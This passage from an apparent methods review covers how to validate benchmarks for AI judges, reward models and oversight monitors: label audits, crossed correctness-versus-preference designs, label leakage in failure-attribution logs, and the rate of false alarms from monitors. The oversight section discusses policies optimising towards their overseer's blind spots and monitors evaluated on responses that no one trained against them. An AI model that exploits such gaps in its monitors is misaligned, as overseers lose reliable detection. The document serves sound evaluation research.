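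| 3. Audit the labels and report reliability | Recheck labels, try to guess them without the evidence, and repeat the test on fresh items | A random sample of items, plus those whose labels strong models reject | A guessing rule comes close to human accuracy, or random error could reorder most of the models |
| 4. Test many models from independent families | Recompute the correlations with whole families left out | Models with different developers, base models and training data, including some of known quality | One family decides the result, or the benchmark misorders the models of known quality |
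| 5. Compare with general capability | See whether the benchmark predicts another test of its trait better than a capability index does | A reliable capability index for the same models | The benchmark adds nothing to the index |
| 6. Check against an outcome from the intended use | Correlate scores with best-of-N results, trained policies or failures caught | Outcomes for at least two policies | Working models with higher scores do no better |
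| 7. Repeat as models change | Rerun the tests on new models and unpublished items | Private items; an open-weight model as a fixed reference | Old and new items rank the models differently |

Failing a step usually narrows the claim the scores can support. For example, a benchmark that fails the fifth step can still help a developer choose among models of very different capability.

Caban proposes that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, should reach at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. These thresholds are conventions. Alpha allows for missing ratings and ordered scales. Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two raters score every item.

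Researchers can't rely on language models alone to audit a benchmark's labels. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark of cases that no monitor should be able to decide from a single record of a system's behaviour. Two leading language models checked and approved all 40 of its subject areas. A simple count then showed that the same side had the larger or later value in 25 of 28 comparable cases, which would happen by chance about once in 37,000 tries. After the researchers repaired the benchmark, three of their main findings disappeared.

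The last step needs a fixed reference, such as an open-weight judge, because companies update hosted models, sometimes without notice. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and describe the results as a snapshot. If only the hosted judge's score changes, the hosted model has probably changed. If both judges' scores change, the cause is more likely the testing software.

### A crossed design for correctness and preference

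Suppose researchers collect 2,000 questions with checkable answers and pair each with one right and one wrong response. An automatic check labels which response is correct, and a majority vote among five people labels which is preferred. The researchers then run four tests on judge models.

| | Choosing from a pair | Rating each response alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Which response is correct? | How likely is this response to be correct, from 1 to 10? |
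| Preference | Which response would most people prefer? | How much would people like this response, from 1 to 10? |

In the rating tests, the response with the higher rating counts as the judge's choice, and a tie earns half a point. Each test uses a different set of 500 questions so that no verdict counts twice. The two labels should conflict on about half of the questions. If they nearly always agreed, a judge could treat both instructions as the same and still score almost as well.

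The expected correlations follow from the model that divides a score's variance into trait, method and error. Error accounts for 0.2 of the variance in all three scenarios below, and the two methods' effects are unrelated.

- **One construct:** the trait's share is 0.7, the method's share is 0.1, and correctness and preference are the same trait.
- **Two traits:** the shares are the same, but the traits correlate at only 0.3.
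- **Mostly method:** the trait's share is 0.2, the method's share is 0.6, and the traits correlate at 0.3.

| Pair of tests | One construct | Two traits | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness by pairs, correctness by ratings | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Preference by pairs, preference by ratings | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correctness by pairs, preference by pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Correctness by ratings, preference by ratings | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
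| Correctness by pairs, preference by ratings | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Correctness by ratings, preference by pairs | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The average same-trait correlation (the top two rows) minus the average same-method correlation (the middle two) is −0.10 for one construct, 0.39 for two traits and −0.46 for mostly method. The four correlations across methods distinguish one construct from mostly method more clearly, averaging 0.70 for one construct and 0.13 for mostly method.

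About 15 independent judges would be enough to tell any two of these scenarios apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. This estimate uses large-sample formulas for correlations that share variables, but these are rough for so few judges, so 20 would be safer. The judges also have to differ enough in accuracy. With 500 questions and accuracy near 75%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. For that error to make up no more than a fifth of the variance in measured accuracy, the judges' true accuracies need a standard deviation of at least about 3.9 points.

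Real results will probably be less clear. Suppose the trait's share is 0.6, the method's share is 0.2 and the traits correlate at 0.5. Scores would then correlate at 0.60 for the same trait measured by different methods, 0.50 for different traits measured by the same method, and 0.30 when both differ. A study would need about 300 independent judges to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.60 and 0.50. With 31 judges, the number of model families that Desai and colleagues tested, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 or more. The design can therefore identify extreme cases, but there are too few models to measure the shares precisely.

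Standard reward models score each response separately, so choosing between two responses always gives the same result as rating each one alone. These models therefore need a different second method. One option is to vary the source of the responses, with one model writing both responses to some questions and two models writing one each for others.

Reward models also take no instructions, so one verdict has to count for both correctness and preference. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the labels conflict. Suppose that reward models' accuracy on the other pairs is unrelated to how often they pick the correct answer in a conflict, and that the two vary equally. The correlation between true correctness and preference scores is then

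$$\frac{(1-q)^2 - q^2}{(1-q)^2 + q^2}$$

A benchmark can score models on how often they pick the correct response and on how often they pick the preferred one. If accuracy on the pairs where these conflict is uncorrelated with accuracy on the other pairs, and both vary equally across models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.98 when a tenth of the pairs conflict, 0.80 when a quarter do, and 0 when half do. Benchmark designers could thus make correctness and preference look like one construct or two just by choosing the mix of pairs. This is a reason to report results on the conflicting pairs separately.

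The methods also have to differ in more than wording. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a grid that tests language models with four methods: a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a prompt with an assigned persona. Agreement across these would show that a score holds up when the prompt is reworded. But all four could share the same items, response format and labels, and a grid can't reveal an influence that is the same for every method.

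### Protocols that researchers have tried

Norman and colleagues recommend a "minimum viable" protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report a chance-corrected measure as the main result.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with stored answers switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
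5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Two of the 16 judges with both measurements, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fail the fifth check. The results also support using more than one benchmark. Swapping the response order changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 was steadier on JudgeBench.

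The protocol requires few resources and catches common faults, but it assumes the benchmarks' labels are correct. With only two benchmarks, it also can't separate the traits being measured from the methods used to measure them. Stability is also weak evidence that a judge notices what matters. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that a judge marking every response as compliant with the law is perfectly reliable but invalid.

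*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with a "validity profile", which measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and how often it changes its verdict when an edit alters that property. The property was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it stronger, for instance by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the format, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided whether each edit changed what was claimed.

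The researchers had seven judges grade the claims. For each judge, they chose a cut-off that kept its verdict the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3%. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope (38.3% on average) than when it made the claim stronger (26.2%). Some of the low sensitivity may come from coarse grading, because a judge can detect a change and still give the same grade.

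Both numbers are necessary. A judge that never changes its verdict has a profile of 1 and 0, and one that changes it after any edit has 0 and 1, so each averages 0.50. Llama 4 Scout passes nearly every stability test, but its average is barely better, at 0.54.

The harmless edits did not cover length, the best-known source of bias, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether padding and added detail left a claim unchanged. In the first batch, they judged that 67.4% of the padded or elaborated sentences claimed more or less than the originals, partly because filler such as "as is well known" adds a claim. Other studies that add supposedly harmless text to test for verbosity bias need the same human check.

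Chen and colleagues also tested how well a predictor could guess labels from surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. When it saw both responses, it matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, 62.4% of the labels in each version of RewardBench and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Choosing the shorter response gave 59.7% on RewardBench. Choosing the longer one works about as well on PPE's human votes, so a judge's preference for short responses would help it on RewardBench and hurt it on PPE. A high figure for surface features reduces what a judge's score can show. If people matched the labels 80% of the time and surface features 67%, only 13 points would be left for real judgement. This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since people may really like longer or better-formatted answers.

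Label guessing works even better on some benchmarks for overseeing agents. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao examined benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of a failed run and names the step or agent at fault. They propose four tests:

- **Input restriction:** try to predict the label from a small part of the log.
- **Cue following:** move the telltale cue, leave the error in place and see whether the judge's answer or accuracy changes.
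- **Residual accuracy:** score the judge only on cases that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- **Aggregation:** recompute the ranking with a different mix of cases or another scoring rule.

In one set of 311 runs by a game-playing agent, a classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs. The benchmark's makers had planted the errors, and in all but one run the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. They lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, while untrained judges lost at most 9. The drop suggests that the trained judges had learned where the reasoning stopped. It is stronger evidence that the labels leak than the classifier's success, because some errors may be obvious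 from one step.

On a second benchmark, partial credit hid a large difference between GPT-4.1 and the strategy of blaming every agent. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of guilty agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

Researchers can also build test cases whose correct order they know in advance. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play five kinds of emotional supporter: one that was ideal, one that always refused, one that flattered, one that gave dry facts and one that pushed advice. A judge scored their conversations on seven qualities. The ideal supporter came first on all seven, which proves little because its prompt described the qualities. The better test was 16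 predictions about how pairs of supporters would compare, of which 13 were right. If the predictions were independent coin tosses, 13 or more would be right about 1% of the time.

All three wrong predictions involved the supporter that always refused. It scored low on holding back advice and on safety, and the researchers argue that the judge was right to treat a canned referral as a brush-off. They may be right, but a test is weak if wrong predictions can also be counted as evidence that the judge works. The flattering supporter had instructions to give advice on every turn, yet it scored 7.0 out of 10 for holding back advice. The same model both played the supporters and judged them, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

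For a reward model benchmark, the equivalent is a set of reward models of known quality. Researchers could train copies on the same data with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels reversed, and check whether the benchmark ranks them in that order. A benchmark that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 120. Malik and colleagues' badly trained models already provide a simple version of this test. The human-preference half of PPE partly fails it, because it ranks one of those models above six ordinary reward models.

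Statistical tests for a predicted order, such as Page's test and the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, can handle larger sets, but passing one is a low standard. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) used 40 prompts that experts had sorted into four levels. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were significantly closer to the experts' than chance, but matched them exactly for only 37.5% of the prompts.

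### What is different about oversight

Most benchmarks contain about as many bad responses as good ones, but serious failures are rare in deployment. Suppose we compare two monitors when one action in 1,000 is a failure.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 90% | 99% |
| Ordinary actions flagged | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy on a balanced benchmark | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Alarms for each failure caught | 12 | 102 |

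The benchmark gives the two monitors the same score, although B would create more than eight times as much work for the people who check its alarms. Plain accuracy on realistic data is no better, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. A benchmark for monitors should report both rates and state how common failures are expected to be.

Testing for rare failures also requires large samples. If a monitor catches all of $n$ failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% therefore takes about 300 failures, far more than ordinary logs are likely to contain. Researchers have to collect extra failures and reweight the results to match realistic failure rates.

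A second difference is that training pushes a policy towards whatever its overseer scores highly. Benchmark responses usually come from models that nobody trained against the overseer under test, so accuracy on them can overstate the overseer's accuracy during training. Researchers can check this by saving responses from several stages of training, getting new labels for a sample from each stage from a source other than the overseer, and measuring the overseer's accuracy on each sample. The benchmark fails if accuracy drops sharply at later stages, or if the best overseer on the original responses is no longer the best on the late ones.

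Third, people can't easily check some of the work they most want models to oversee, such as long proofs or large programs, so agreement with human labels means less there. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) calls such agreement an incomplete standard even for software diagrams. It tests judges by planting faults in the diagrams, so that the right verdict is known without a vote. It also warns that a panel of judges may share blind spots, so their agreement can't replace labels.

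Planted faults differ from natural ones, however. In a third benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Each was right on 82 of the 163 failures overall, but that tie depended on the mix of planted and natural errors. The two kinds also came from different subjects, which may explain part of the difference. A suite should therefore include both kinds and score them separately. It should also include tasks whose answers a program can check but the raters can't, to measure how often human labels are wrong.

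### Cost, sample size and plural aims

Some steps of a full validation require few resources. Xu and Gao's experiments used about 20 hours of GPU time and no new annotation, and Huang and colleagues' five supporters cost $1.47. The crossed design needs 10,000 human votes, fewer than Frick and colleagues collected to compare their trained policies. With pairs shown in both orders, 20 judges would give 4,000 verdicts each, or 80,000 in total, compared with 541,000 in Norman and colleagues' study. Training runs require the most resources, but a developer who only wants to select among finished answers can skip them. Others can follow Kane's advice and begin with the most doubtful step.

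The shortage of independent models is harder to overcome. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) bases its multitrait-multimethod matrix on 25 models, but a sample of that size would leave intervals almost as wide as those for the 21 judges. Adding models related to those 25 would narrow the intervals less than adding the same number of independent models.

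Researchers can partly avoid the problem by experimenting on each model separately. Chen and colleagues needed only seven judges because their evidence came from hundreds of edits, each with a known effect on the right verdict. Such experiments can show that a given judge misses a certain kind of change, but not that two abilities vary separately across models. Training more reward models also helps, as long as they have different base models and data. Otherwise, researchers should publish the wide intervals and make weaker claims.

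Gehrmann's more basic objection is that what counts as a good response depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation that runs it. This would mean that reward models built for different organisations are not comparable, which calls general benchmarks into question. The objection is strong for safety norms and preferences, because a bank and a hospital may want opposite answers to the same request, and validation can't show which is right. It is much weaker for correctness, because a wrong sum is wrong for both. Suite designers can allow for this by stating whose norm each set of labels follows and validating each construct separately. Disagreement between two safety tests with different norms is then expected and doesn't count as a failure.

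### One average or several scores

Averaging scores that measure the same trait is useful because their errors partly cancel, but averaging scores for different traits can hide changes that matter. Huang and colleagues used nine scores to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 as an emotional supporter. On a ten-point scale, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44, but the average fell by only 0.32 because the other eight changes were smaller and partly cancelled each other.

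An average score can also hide that a model is better at one task. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on hard pairs of translations from a multilingual version of RewardBench. For translations from English, CometKiwi was more accurate than GPT-4o, with 86% against 80% for Chinese and 68% against 61% for German. For translations into English, it was less accurate, with 59% against 77% from Chinese and 59% against 71% from German. GPT-4o has the higher average, 72% against 68%, but a developer who only translates from English into Chinese should choose CometKiwi, which is also much smaller.

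Separate scores have a cost too, because each rests on fewer items and the differences between them are noisier still. If two scores with equal variance have a reliability of $\rho$ each and correlate at $r$, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and their correlation is 0.60, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.50, so half of the apparent variation in models' strengths and weaknesses is random error. A suite should therefore report a separate score only for constructs that passed the crossed design, with an interval for each score and for the differences between them. Developers who need a single number can then apply their own weights, and set a minimum for any ability that a high score elsewhere can't make up for.
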